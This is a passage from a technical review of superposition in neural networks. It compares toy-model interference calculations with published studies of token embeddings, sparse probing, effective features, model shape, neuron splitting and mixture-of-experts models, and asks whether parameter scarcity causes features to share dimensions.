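If all 2n features share the m dimensions, the squared overlap between any two directions is about 1/m. The interference in each readout then has a variance of about k/m, assuming that the contributions are uncorrelated. Over all the readouts, this adds up to

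2n × k/m = 2nk/m

Now suppose the layer reserves half its dimensions for each subject. Squared overlaps within a subject double to about 2/m, but only the n readouts for the subject of the text pick up any interference. The total is

n × 2k/m = 2nk/m

With 5,000 features per subject, 25 of them active, and 1,000 dimensions, the total interference is 250 whether the subjects share dimensions or split them. Splitting halves the number of readouts that suffer interference but doubles the interference in each one. The exact Welch bound lowers both totals to 225, so geometry alone gives no reason to prefer sharing or splitting.

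A context signal would favour sharing dimensions. If the layer also records the subject of the text, the model can use that information to switch off the readouts for the absent subject. Total interference then falls to nk/m, or 125, with shared dimensions. It stays at 250 with split dimensions because those readouts were already off.

A threshold has a similar effect. Suppose a readout reports a feature only when its estimate exceeds 0.5, and the interference follows a normal distribution. Its standard deviation is 0.16 with shared dimensions and 0.22 with split ones, and this small difference greatly changes how often interference alone crosses the threshold. Sharing gives about 8 false reports at a time and splitting about 63. (Below a width of about 200, splitting would give fewer false reports, but by then roughly 8% of all the readouts would be wrong under either arrangement.)

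Both advantages depend on each text keeping to one subject. If a text activated k features of each subject together, the interference in each readout would be the same whether the subjects shared dimensions or split them. A context signal could not suppress either subject's features, and a threshold would produce the same number of false positives in both cases.

Penalizing connections favours splitting the dimensions between subjects. With shared dimensions, each of the 10,000 readouts needs 1,000 weights, or 10 million in total. Splitting the dimensions halves this to 500 weights per readout and 5 million in total. If connections were limited but width was not, a designer could use the saved weights to give each subject 1,000 dimensions, which would cut the total interference from 250 to 125. A dense transformer doesn't allow this, because its width is fixed and its weight matrices are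 full. Leaving half the readout weights at zero would waste parameters that training could use, which is another reason to share dimensions when parameters are scarce.

### Features that occur together

The thought experiment treats all interference as harmful. In real text, related features tend to occur together, and overlap between them can help.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* by training Elhage and colleagues' ReLU model on real text. They discarded very common words, such as prepositions, from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and kept the 10,000 most frequent of the rest. Each input recorded which of these words appeared in a passage of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The model had to compress this record into far fewer dimensions and reconstruct it. Because every feature was a word, the researchers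 could look up each word's direction in the weights.

The word "Beatles" shows how overlap can help. When it was the only word in the input, the model almost completely failed to reconstruct it. In whole passages, the model explained more than half the variance in whether the word was present, because related words such as the band members' surnames raised the estimate. These other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles". A negative bias and the ReLU limited false positives in similar passages without the word.

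Related words also had similar directions, which formed clusters for topics such as sport. The months formed a circle in calendar order, because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages. The clusters were distinct in a model with 200 dimensions and weaker in one with 800, but they returned when the researchers added weight decay.

Prieto and colleagues explain the effect of weight decay by the size of the weights each method needs. If the model reads every word separately and uses the ReLU to remove the interference, each word's direction needs a length of about 1, so the squared weights add up to about 10,000, the number of words. If the model instead reconstructs the words from the m strongest patterns of co-occurrence, the squared weights add up to only m. Weight decay penalizes this much less, but the reconstruction loses whatever those patterns don't capture.

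Both methods can operate in one model. With 800 dimensions, a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words to the researchers' standard, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear readout. Words that the model reconstructed poorly still fell into sensible clusters, so clustering is not evidence that a model represents the words accurately.

A cluster is also not a removable module. The compressed layer in this model has no special axes, so a cluster need not match any group of neurons. Related words depend on each other too. "December" helps the model reconstruct "Christmas", so deleting the direction for "December" would make the model worse at reconstructing "Christmas".

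In the layer for cookery and law, the features of each subject would probably move closer together for the same reason, even without a penalty on connections. A map of their directions could then show two distinct groups even if neither subject had dimensions of its own. Prieto and colleagues also found clusters and a circle of months in a two-layer transformer, but they had trained it to list the words that had already appeared, which is easier than predicting the next word.

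### Separate functions with superposed features

One objection to this comparison is that the two accounts are compatible. A network could use separate pairs of neurons for French and for code, and superpose features within each pair.

Such a network is possible, but something in training has to favor the separation. In the layer for cookery and law, reserving dimensions for each subject gains nothing unless training penalizes connections. A more plausible compromise for a dense transformer is to share the residual stream and divide the neurons. The features of both subjects could overlap in the stream, while separate neurons read them and a context signal silences the neurons for the absent subject. An experimenter could then delete the law neurons and leave cookery largely intact, even though neither subject had its own dimensions in the stream. The GPT-2 model with a width of 1,600 has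 6,400 neurons in each layer, so it has more room for separate neurons than for separate dimensions.

Overlaps between features could show whether subjects have their own dimensions. In the example with 1,000 dimensions, the average squared overlap between a cookery feature and a law feature would be about 0.001 under pure sharing and zero under complete separation. Overlaps within a subject are less informative, because features that occur together may have similar directions under either arrangement.

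To show that neurons form a module, a researcher would have to delete them. Finding neurons that are active only in legal texts is not enough, since they may also carry information that other functions need. The researcher would choose a group of neurons using one set of texts, delete it, and measure the loss on new texts about both subjects. Repeating the procedure with an arbitrary division of the texts would give a baseline. If the group is a module, the damage from deleting it should be much more selective than in the baseline.

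Testing whether scarcity causes modules to form requires models that differ only in the supply of one resource, because finding a clear module would not show that scarcity had caused it. If a shortage of width leads to separation, deleting the parts used for one subject should damage other subjects less in narrower models, whereas if it leads to sharing, the damage should be greater.

The predictions therefore depend on which resource is short and under what conditions:

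| Resource that is short | Condition | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Width | Sparse features and nonlinear readouts | Features share dimensions, and some drop out if the layer is very narrow |
| Width | Features that often occur together | Clusters of overlapping directions, which need not be removable |
| Neurons | One undivided layer with cross-entropy loss | Neurons serve several functions |
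| Neurons in each group | Separable tasks and few connections between groups | Some specialization by group |
| Connections | Separable tasks | More modular wiring, with separate functions if communication is narrow enough |
| Storage in bits | Training data exceed what the weights can hold | The model stores a smaller share of the data, in no particular arrangement |

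## Signs of superposition in dense language models

Ordinary pretraining appears to favour shared dimensions, but the evidence for this comes from toy models and calculations. Researchers have also looked for superposition in trained language models, mostly by measuring how much directions overlap or by testing which neurons respond to a feature. They can detect superposition this way, but they can attribute it to parameter scarcity only if the models they compare differ in little else.

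### A toy model with adjustable superposition

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) asked why the loss of language models falls as a power of model size. They started from the ReLU model of Elhage and colleagues and gave the features unequal frequencies, usually proportional to i^(−a) for the feature of rank i. On average, one feature was active at a time. The smaller experiments had 1,000 features and widths from 10 to 100, and the larger ones had 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024.

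They also found that they could use weight decay to control the amount of superposition without changing the data. With positive weight decay, the directions of rare features shrink almost to zero. Their negative version pulls the length of every direction towards 1, so even the rarest features keep a direction. They counted a feature as represented if its direction was longer than 1/2. The exact threshold hardly mattered, because nearly all lengths were close to either 0 or 1.

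With moderate positive weight decay, the model represented roughly the m most frequent features and dropped the rest. Liu and colleagues call this weak superposition, although it is barely superposition at all. The loss then comes almost entirely from dropped features:

L ≈ 4/3 × (sum of the frequencies of the dropped features)

The factor 4/3 is the average squared strength of an active feature. If a is above 1 and features far outnumber dimensions, this sum falls as m^(−(a − 1)). For a = 1.5, doubling the width lowers the loss by about 29%. When the frequencies fell off differently, such as exponentially, the loss did not follow a power law.

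With negative weight decay, the model represented every feature, a regime called strong superposition. In this regime, the loss comes from interference and roughly halves when the width m doubles, as the 1/m rule predicts. In the larger experiments, the loss fell as m to the power −1.01, −1.0 and −0.89 for three quite different frequency distributions.

Very unequal frequencies are an exception, because a layer has room for only about m²/2 directions with small, nearly equal overlaps. Rarer features must overlap more. If a is above 1.5, these rarer features dominate the loss, which then falls as m^(−2(a − 1)). Liu and colleagues found this rule by experiment and did not derive it from a full solution of the model.

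| | Weak superposition | Strong superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Positive | Negative |
| Features represented | About m | All n |
| Main source of loss | Dropped features | Interference |
| Loss when frequencies fall as i^(−a) | m^(−(a − 1)), for a above 1 | 1/m up to a = 1.5, then m^(−2(a − 1)) |
| Loss for other frequency distributions tested | No reliable power law | Close to 1/m |

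At the same width, models with strong superposition had lower loss. The comparison also shows that two models with the same shortage of dimensions can pack very different numbers of features into them, depending on how training treats the weights.

### The output layers of released models

Liu and colleagues tested the idea on language models by examining the output layer, treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature. This layer has a vector of m numbers for each token. The model projects its final activation vector onto each of these to get that token's score for the softmax. The tests covered four families of open models: OPT (125 million to 66 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion), Pythia (70 million to 12 billion) and the four sizes of GPT-2.

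Liu and colleagues concluded that the models were in strong superposition because every token had a direction of substantial length and the vocabularies were much larger than the widths. The average squared overlap between token directions fell roughly as 1/m, although the measurements were too noisy for them to fit a line.

They then measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted

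L = C/m^s + L₀

They used the same C and s for all the models, but a separate L₀ for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection. The fit gave s = 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the toy model's value of 1. They also estimated s for the Chinchilla models, where N grows as m^2.52 and the parameter term of the loss formula falls as N^−0.35, so s = 2.52 × 0.35 = 0.88 ± 0.06.

The toy model uses squared error, whereas language models use cross-entropy. To connect the two, Liu and colleagues consider a final activation vector that points exactly along the correct token's direction. Any remaining loss comes from the scores of the other tokens, which depend on their overlaps with the correct one. For small overlaps, the width-dependent part of the loss is proportional to the squared overlaps, and hence to 1/m. The argument leaves out any loss from the earlier layers, which have to compute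 the vector's direction.

The lengths of the token directions are poor evidence that the model represents every token well. A model needs to give a rare token a very low score in most contexts, and a direction of zero length would always give a score of zero. Even a token the model represents poorly therefore needs a direction with some length that points away from most activations. Liu and colleagues themselves suggest this as a reason why language models keep directions for rare tokens without negative weight decay.

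The overlaps are also less informative than they look. The largest GPT-2 has 50,257 token directions in 1,600 dimensions. For that many directions of equal length, the Welch bound requires an average squared overlap of at least 0.000605, and random directions average 1/1,600, or 0.000625. A freshly initialized model would therefore follow the 1/m rule almost as closely as any arrangement could. Overlaps could be much larger in a trained model whose token directions had bunched together, so a model can fail this test. But passing it does not show that training arranged the directions to limit interference.

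The exponent of 0.88 has several possible explanations. Wider models are usually deeper. If N is proportional to layers × m² and grows as m^2.52, doubling the width comes with about 43% more layers. The fit cannot separate the effects of width and depth, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the loss they attribute to size comes from limited depth. The 0.88 is also a conversion of an exponent that other researchers had already measured for N, so any theory that explains that exponent would pass this test.

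Weak superposition could also produce the observed exponent. If the frequencies of the features inside a model fell as i^(−1.9), dropping the rarest features would give a loss proportional to m^(−0.9). Token frequencies in the four text collections fall more slowly, with an exponent a close to 1, for which weak superposition predicts almost no improvement with width, but the model's features need not be tokens. Liu and colleagues mention another explanation, a toy model from 2024 in which many noisy parts perform the same task and averaging them gives a loss proportional to 1/m. They consider it more relevant to networks with plentiful parameters.

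Treating tokens as features is the biggest limitation for the question of scarcity. The number of tokens per output dimension is the vocabulary size divided by the width. The designers fix both before training, so training a model for longer cannot change the ratio. Longer training could add features to the hidden layers, such as representations of rarer facts, but measurements of the output layer would not count them.

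Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that encouraging superposition could help small models match larger ones. They point to nGPT, a 2024 design that keeps the model's vectors at a fixed length, much as their negative weight decay does. nGPT trained faster than a standard transformer, which they attribute to stronger superposition, but the speedup could have other causes.

### Overlaps between token embeddings

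The input embedding table also gives every token a vector of m numbers. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, compared these tables in dozens of open models and found that many of the narrower models lack the nearly perpendicular vectors that superposition seems to require.

Guha calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of tokens, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. If the similarities have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the measure is

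ε = μ + 2σ

The idea is that most pairs of tokens are unrelated and have similarities below ε, while related pairs such as "cat" and "cats" have similarities above it. If so, ε estimates how much unrelated directions can overlap in a model. Guha describes the threshold as a heuristic.

The models fell into two groups, with ε above 0.2 in one and at most about 0.1 in the other. Most models in the first group were relatively narrow, and nearly all had tied embeddings, which means they used the same matrix for input and output. The table shows a selection of dense models. Its last two columns give ε for random directions, which have μ = 0 and σ = 1/√m, and the ratio of the measured ε to that value.

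| Model | Width m | Measured ε | ε for random directions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 896 | 0.360 | 0.067 | 5.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 2,048 | 0.210 | 0.044 | 4.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3,584 | 0.075 | 0.033 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8,192 | 0.061 | 0.022 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 0.282 | 0.044 | 6.4 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 2,048 | 0.063 | 0.044 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.055 | 0.031 | 1.8 |
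| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 0.016 | 3.1 |

Guha concludes that models in the first group do not appear to use superposition in their embeddings. This does not show that small models in general have less superposition. TinyLlama 1.1B and Llama 3.2 1B have similar sizes and the same width but fall into different groups, so width does not explain the difference between them.

A high ε can also come from a component that all the embeddings share. Suppose each embedding is the sum of a common vector of length 0.5 and an individual vector of length 1, and the individual vectors are perpendicular to each other and to the common one. The cosine similarity of any two embeddings is then 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, even though their individual parts do not overlap. In a tied model, the common vector adds the same amount to every token's output score, which does not change the softmax output. The models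 in Guha's first group had average similarities between about 0.1 and 0.9, so a common component could account for much of the difference. Subtracting the average embedding before measuring the similarities would test this.

Within the second group, wider models tended to have a lower ε. Guha suggests that larger models may use their extra width for stability rather than for packing in more directions. But ε falls with width even for random directions, and relative to that baseline, Llama 3.1 405B has more overlap than TinyLlama.

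The results also complicate the 1/m rule of Liu and colleagues. The average squared overlap, μ² + σ², is at least ε²/5. For Qwen 2.5 0.5B, this minimum is 0.026, about 23 times 1/m. If that model is tied, as nearly all the models in its group are, its output layer has the same large overlaps. The overlaps might still shrink as models get wider, but they would be far larger than the toy model predicts.

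Guha also estimates how many nearly perpendicular directions would fit in each model, using a formula fitted to experiments in which gradient descent pushed up to 32,000 directions apart. For Llama 2 7B, with a width of 4,096 and an ε of 0.0645, the formula gives about 40 million directions. A simpler formula from the same study fits the experiments almost as well but gives about 2 billion. Guha warns that the absolute numbers are unreliable, and neither estimate shows how many directions the model uses.

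The embeddings cannot show how much superposition the hidden layers have. Guha leaves open whether the first group uses superposition internally, and adds that explaining the trend within the second group would take expensive experiments that vary only the architecture's width.

### Shared and dedicated neurons in Pythia

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) compared the internals of seven models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested for more than 100 features in ten categories, including the language of a text, parts of speech, compound words and the occupations of famous people.

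Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probing. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property of the text from a model's activations, and they limited each probe to at most k feed-forward neurons from one layer. If a probe with k = 1 reliably detects French, a single neuron carries that information, but if the probe needs many neurons, the feature is spread over them.

In the early layers, the researchers found neurons that each responded to many unrelated phrases. The model represented a compound such as "social security" by a combination of several such neurons. A combination can be much more specific than any of its neurons. If three neurons each respond independently to 1 phrase in 100, all three respond together to only 1 phrase in a million. The researchers used toy models to interpret the sizes of the weights and biases, which suggested to them that the first quarter of the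 feed-forward layers had much more superposition than the rest.

The middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to broader properties of the context, such as the text being in French or Python. This division fits the toy models reasonably well, because there are far more possible phrases than neurons and each phrase is rare, whereas a natural or programming language can stay relevant for a whole document. The same dense models contained both shared and dedicated neurons.

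Larger models represented features with fewer neurons on average, but individual features changed in different ways. Some gained a dedicated neuron only in larger models. Others split, so that a neuron for a broad feature in a small model was replaced by neurons for narrower features in a larger one. Many hardly changed, or changed without a clear pattern.

This is the best evidence in these studies that a smaller model shares its neurons more, and it counts against the idea that scarcity produces dedicated neurons. But the evidence is indirect. A larger model has more neurons in each layer, so its best single neuron may match a feature better partly by chance. It is also hard to verify that a neuron is dedicated. A neuron that responds to all French text and some other text might be polysemantic, or it might represent a broader feature such as Romance languages. Gurnee and colleagues thought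 their methods could not support definite claims about neurons with a single meaning.

The comparison also mixes several kinds of scarcity. A larger Pythia model has more neurons, a greater width and usually more layers. Every model trained on the same text, so the 70-million-parameter model also trained on about 99 times as many tokens per parameter as the 6.9-billion-parameter model. If features share neurons more in the small model, the cause could be its size, its long training relative to its size, or both.

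### Counting effective features

Probes can only find features that a researcher thought of in advance. Sparse autoencoders can find features without that guidance. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Templeton and colleagues (2024) used this method to extract millions of interpretable features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Guha cites that result as direct evidence of superposition, since the model's width is far smaller than the number of features. The result covers only one model, so it does not show how the number of features depends on scarcity.

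Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, turned sparse autoencoders into a measure of superposition that can be compared between networks. They calculate each learned feature's share sᵢ of the total activation and combine the shares into a number of effective features:

F = exp(−Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ)

Dividing F by the number of neurons in the layer gives the effective features per neuron, and a ratio above 1 indicates superposition. If four features have equal shares of the activation in a layer with two neurons, F is 4 and the ratio is 2. If one feature accounts for 70% of the activation and the other three for 10% each, F is about 2.6 and the ratio about 1.3. In toy models, where the correct value is known, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with it.

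Bereska and colleagues did vary capacity, but in image classifiers. They used adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small image changes designed to fool it. Its effect on superposition depended on how much capacity the network had for its task. The number of effective features rose when tasks were simple and capacity was ample, and fell when tasks were harder or capacity was lower. They found this pattern in several kinds of network, on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small colour photographs. The rise is unexpected if superposition makes networks vulnerable to such changes, because adversarial training should then reduce superposition.

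This result is a reason not to assume that tighter capacity always means more superposition. It resembles Guo and colleagues' finding that, below the critical width, narrower layers in toy models drop features faster than they lose dimensions. But the result comes from experiments on how networks respond to adversarial training, so it does not show that a small language model has fewer features per neuron than a large one after ordinary training.

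Two of their other experiments support the same conclusion. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, acted like a reduction in capacity and lowered the number of effective features. The number also fell sharply in networks that first memorized their training examples and only much later learned the general rule, so longer training at a fixed size reduced superposition in these networks. They learned small algorithmic tasks, though, and a language model's training text is far more varied.

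Bereska and colleagues measured only one language model, Pythia-70M. The number of effective features peaked in its early feed-forward layers and then declined. This agrees with what Gurnee and colleagues found in early layers, but comparing layers within one model does not vary the model's capacity.

Any measure of this kind is affected by the faults of sparse autoencoders. Shi and colleagues note that an autoencoder can split one network feature into several dictionary entries. If two features have equal shares and the autoencoder splits one of them in half, F rises from 2 to about 2.8 although the network has not changed. They also cite a 2026 result in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. Bereska and colleagues report that, with suitable regularization, their count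 settles as the dictionary grows. A fair comparison between language models would still need matching autoencoders and a check that the result does not depend on their settings.

### Expansion and compression during pretraining

Measuring one model at several points in training comes closer to varying the tokens-per-parameter ratio, since N stays the same while D grows. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) did this in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, using checkpoints of Pythia and of OLMo-2, an open model family from the research institute Ai2.

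They collected the final activation vectors for about 10,000 pieces of text and measured how evenly the variance was spread over perpendicular directions. Their main statistic, the effective rank, uses the same formula as the effective features of Bereska and colleagues, with shares of variance in place of shares of activation. The effective rank is m if all m directions have equal variance, and close to 1 if one direction has nearly all the variance.

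While the loss fell steadily, the effective rank went through three phases:

- **Warm-up:** it collapsed quickly, and the model produced repetitive text that ignored the context.
- **Expansion:** it grew by a factor of two to three. The model's predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short phrases in the training text.
- **Compression:** it fell again as variance concentrated in the leading directions. The match with short phrases levelled off or declined slightly, while most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, came in this phase.

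The pattern also appeared in intermediate layers and in models with fewer than a billion parameters. OLMo-2 7B showed signs of further expansion and compression later in training.

Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a small linear model trained with cross-entropy. The model separated the frequent classes first and then the rare ones. When it had fewer dimensions than classes, it had to reuse directions already used for frequent classes, which concentrated the variance. Compression disappeared when they made all classes equally frequent or gave the model enough dimensions. When they replaced cross-entropy with squared error, the effective rank only grew. A shortage of width is therefore one cause of compression in this toy model.

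Effective rank measures how evenly variance is spread across dimensions, so compression does not necessarily mean that superposition is growing. Two features at right angles in a plane and three features 120° apart can both spread their variance evenly over the plane, giving an effective rank of 2, but only the three features are in superposition. Effective rank cannot exceed the number of dimensions, m, so it cannot count features beyond that number. It could fall because features share directions more closely, because some features become less active, or because a few become much stronger.

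The directions with little variance still mattered. When the researchers kept only the ten directions with the most variance in Pythia-1B, its accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, fell from 84% to 23%. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 85%. Compression had therefore not moved the model's useful information into a few dimensions.

These checkpoints reach far beyond the compute-optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. OLMo-2 7B trained on about 4 trillion tokens, or roughly 570 per parameter, and passed that ratio after only 3.5% of the run. But a checkpoint is not equivalent to a finished model trained on less text, because its learning rate is still high. The same problem distorted the early scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues. A change between two checkpoints could therefore come from the extra text or from the learning-rate schedule.

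### The missing tokens-per-parameter experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained language models of the same size on widely different amounts of text and then measured their superposition or how separable their functions are. The effect of overtraining on either is therefore unknown. Studies of released models cannot isolate this effect, because those models differ in too many other ways.

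Comparisons between model families are the least reliable. Llama 3.2 1B and TinyLlama have nearly the same size and the same width, but their embeddings differ greatly. Their developers used different training text and recipes, and any of these differences could matter more than the number of tokens per parameter. Tokenizers also complicate the comparison, because a larger vocabulary puts more directions into the same width and splits the same text into fewer tokens, which changes both the overlaps between directions and the number of tokens per parameter.

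Comparing models within a family removes many of these differences, but the ratio of training tokens to parameters usually still depends on model size. In Pythia, the models with the most tokens per parameter are also the narrowest and have the fewest neurons. No statistical adjustment can separate the effects of size and ratio when one determines the other. Checkpoints of a single model avoid that problem and are the best data available, but the learning rate also changes between checkpoints.

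Researchers could test this directly by training several copies of one architecture on the same mixture of text, each with a complete learning-rate schedule, at ratios such as 20, 200 and 2,000 tokens per parameter. They could then apply the same probes and matching sparse autoencoders to every copy, and delete groups of neurons to see whether longer training makes functions easier to separate. Small models would need relatively little compute. By the usual estimate of 6ND operations, training a 100-million-parameter model at 2,000 tokens per parameter takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, around 6,000 times fewer than Llama 3 8B. Repeating the runs at a second width would show whether any effect of longer training depends on how many dimensions the model has.

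## Adding neurons or experts at a fixed parameter or compute budget

If features share dimensions or neurons because a network has too few, adding dimensions or neurons should reduce the sharing. But in model families such as Pythia, models with more dimensions and neurons also have more parameters. Several studies separate these quantities by making a network wider, or giving it more neurons, while holding its parameter count or compute per token fixed.

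### Two shapes with the same number of parameters

N is roughly proportional to layers × m², so removing three quarters of a model's layers makes room to double its width without adding parameters. In *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, Katta (2024) argues that this creates a problem for the theory of superposition. Kaplan and colleagues found that models of the same size but quite different shapes reach nearly the same loss. Katta assumes that two such models, trained on the same text, learn the same features, but the wider model has fewer dimensions across all its layers to hold them.

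The table applies his reasoning to the shape of the largest GPT-2 and to a model twice as wide, with an invented total of 768,000 features.

| | Narrow model | Wide model |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 48 | 12 |
| Width m | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Parameters N | 1.47 billion | 1.47 billion |
| Dimensions, all layers | 76,800 | 38,400 |
| Features per dimension, if each feature is in one layer | 10 | 20 |
| Features per dimension, if every feature is in every layer | 480 | 240 |

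Katta assigns each feature to one layer, so on his count the wide model packs twice as many features into each dimension. He then uses a result from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, which Elhage and colleagues had applied to superposition. To recover n features that are each active with probability p, a layer needs a width of at least

m ≥ c × n × p × ln(1/p)

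where c is an unspecified constant. Katta treats this lower bound as an equality, which makes the number of features per dimension depend only on p. But p is a property of the text, and both models trained on the same text. He concludes that either superposition is an incomplete theory of how models represent features, or models with equal loss do not learn the same ones.

The contradiction disappears if the formula is only a lower bound. With c = 1 and p = 0.01, a layer can hold up to about 22 features per dimension, so 10 and 20 are both possible. Guo and colleagues' toy models also packed features to very different degrees at the same sparsity, depending on their width. (Their formula for the critical width is the same as this bound with c = 1.)

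Assigning each feature to one layer is also doubtful, because a feature that an early layer adds to the residual stream can stay there for later layers to use. If every feature stayed in every layer, the wide model would have half as many features per dimension as the narrow one, which reverses the result. Katta's count makes more sense for feed-forward neurons, since a model may need to compute a feature only once.

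Two models can also reach the same loss for different reasons. Extra width reduces interference and extra layers allow more steps of computation, so a wider, shallower model could match a narrower, deeper one.

Katta's more lasting point is that how much computation a model can do depends on its parameters, while superposition theory is based only on the number of dimensions. Shi and colleagues review a related result by Adler and Shavit. For certain families of logical tasks with few active inputs, a network of fixed depth needs more width to compute the tasks than to store their answers. The width needed for storage may therefore be a poor guide to how many features a working model can use. Katta considers whether features could be spread over several layers, but notes that the number of features would then have to grow faster than the number of neurons.

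### 152 model shapes at fixed parameter counts

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained small language models in 152 shapes at twelve parameter counts, from 0.3 million to 50 million. They adjusted the feed-forward layers so that the parameter totals of the models at each count matched to within 0.5%.

The best number of layers rose from 6 at 0.3 million parameters to 20 at 10 million and 40 at 50 million. This suggests that interference from a lack of width was not the only problem, since the widest and shallowest model should otherwise have had the lowest loss at every size. According to the fitted trend, a model with ten times the parameters should be about 2.9 times deeper and only 1.9 times wider. These results may exaggerate the value of depth because the models read text one byte at a time. They need much less width for a vocabulary of 256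 bytes than an ordinary language model needs for some 50,000 tokens.

Sun and colleagues connect shape with superposition through the model's gradients. For each input x, they find the matrix J(x), which records how much each output changes when each part of the input changes slightly. They then calculate

G = average of J(x)ᵀJ(x) over many inputs

and take the square root of the sum of the squared entries of G. This number is large when small changes in the input have a strong effect on the output, and larger still when changes to different parts of the input have similar effects.

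In models with 10 million parameters or more, the shapes with lower loss also had a lower gradient measure. The correlation was at least 0.95 at each of the five parameter counts in this range. At 1 million and 1.6 million parameters, the correlations were −0.19 and −0.06.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the measure does not count features. In the ReLU toy model, it depends on the overlaps between feature directions, their lengths, and how often each output is above zero. It is zero for any predictor that ignores its input, so a low value can mean that a network represents no features at all. In one of their toy experiments, a predictor that always gave the average of the training data had a slightly lower loss than the trained network, 0.9924 against 0.9932. A high value is not always bad, because in a simple regression without noise, learning more of the true signal raises the measure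 and lowers the error.

The study shows that the better model shapes at 10 million parameters and above are less sensitive to small changes in their input, but it does not establish whether they have less superposition. Sun and colleagues matched the models' parameter counts but not their compute, and the number of attention heads changed along with the width.

### Splitting neurons without adding weights

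Besides removing layers, a designer can make room for more neurons by giving each neuron fewer connections. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, started with small classifiers already trained for 25 passes through the data. They split each hidden neuron into two or four new ones and gave each new neuron a different part of the original's inputs, so the split added no input weights. Each new neuron also received a copy of the original's output weights. To offset these copies, the researchers deleted the smallest weights until the number of nonzero weights was the same as before. They then trained the split and unsplit networks for another 25 passes.

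Their simplest task was to evaluate a logical formula of the form "x₁ to x₄ are all true, or x₅ to x₈ are all true, or …". Each group of four variables is a clause, and the researchers treated each clause as a feature. With eight clauses, the results were:

| Network | Hidden neurons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unsplit | 8 | 78.7% |
| Split at random | 16 | 88.7% |
| Split by clause | 16 | 99.4% |

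The split by clause had an unfair advantage because the researchers used their knowledge of the formula to keep each clause's four variables together. The random split is the better test of adding neurons, and it closed about half the gap.

Random splitting helps by making collisions rarer. Two clauses can collide in a neuron that reads all eight of their variables. If each new neuron reads a random half of the inputs, the chance that it reads all eight is about 1 in 256. Splitting also doubles the number of neurons, so the expected number of collisions falls by a factor of about 128.

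However, splitting a neuron can send the variables of a clause to different new neurons. With 32 variables, a random split of one neuron keeps a given clause together about 10% of the time. With eight original neurons, about 43% of clauses therefore have no new neuron that reads all four of their variables. This may explain much of the difference between the random split and the split by clause. The problem shrinks in larger networks because each clause has more chances to stay together.

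Kong and colleagues also found that splitting raised total feature capacity and usually made the neurons' weights less alike. Accuracy improved most in the networks where these measures changed most.

The method also worked on pictures of clothing and on photographs, most of which an existing network, CLIP, had first converted into vectors. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, splitting doubled the accuracy in some cases. A random four-way split of a 32-neuron network matched an unsplit network with 1.2 times as many nonzero weights. Grouping related inputs worked no better than splitting them at random, probably because the grouping method did not find the true features.

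The gains shrank as the original network got wider, as expected if splitting works by relieving a shortage of neurons. They persisted when the researchers increased the number of image classes along with the number of neurons. For the logical formulas, the gain in an eight-neuron network rose with the number of clauses up to about 16 clauses, then levelled off.

Networks with as many neurons and nonzero weights as the split networks, but with overlapping sets of inputs, generally did worse, so the benefit depended on how the connections were arranged as well as on the number of neurons.

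Storing a sparse network also takes memory to record where its nonzero weights are, so fixing the number of nonzero weights does not quite fix the memory budget. With a four-way split, recording which new neuron keeps an input weight takes 2 bits, an eighth of the size of a 16-bit weight. That would cancel more than half of the memory saving on CIFAR-100, where the split network needed about 17% fewer nonzero weights. Kong and colleagues caution that any gain in speed depends on hardware and software for sparse networks. They did not test transformers.

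### Why experts might need less superposition

A mixture of experts adds neurons without adding compute, but it does add parameters. Elhage and colleagues predicted that it would reduce superposition. In a dense model, a neuron uses the same compute on every token, even if its feature appears only once in a million tokens, so sharing the neuron among many rare features makes better use of that compute. In a mixture of experts, a neuron uses compute only on the tokens routed to its expert. The model could therefore replace one shared neuron with several dedicated neurons in different experts at no extra compute.

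The open mixture-of-experts model OLMoE-1B-7B, for example, has 64 experts per layer with 1,024 neurons each, and its router chooses 8 experts for each token. The model therefore computes 8,192 of its 65,536 neurons per layer for each token, the same number as the dense model OLMo-1B has in each layer.

The prediction holds only if the router can separate the inputs that need different neurons. It also applies only to the neurons, because all the experts in a layer read from and write to the same m dimensions of the residual stream. The experts could have clearer neurons while the residual stream has as much superposition as before.

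### Toy experts

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, extended the ReLU toy model to test this prediction. Each expert compresses the input into its own narrow layer and reconstructs it, and a trained router chooses the experts for each input. In their main comparison, four models had 100 equally important features and the same number of parameters, apart from the router:

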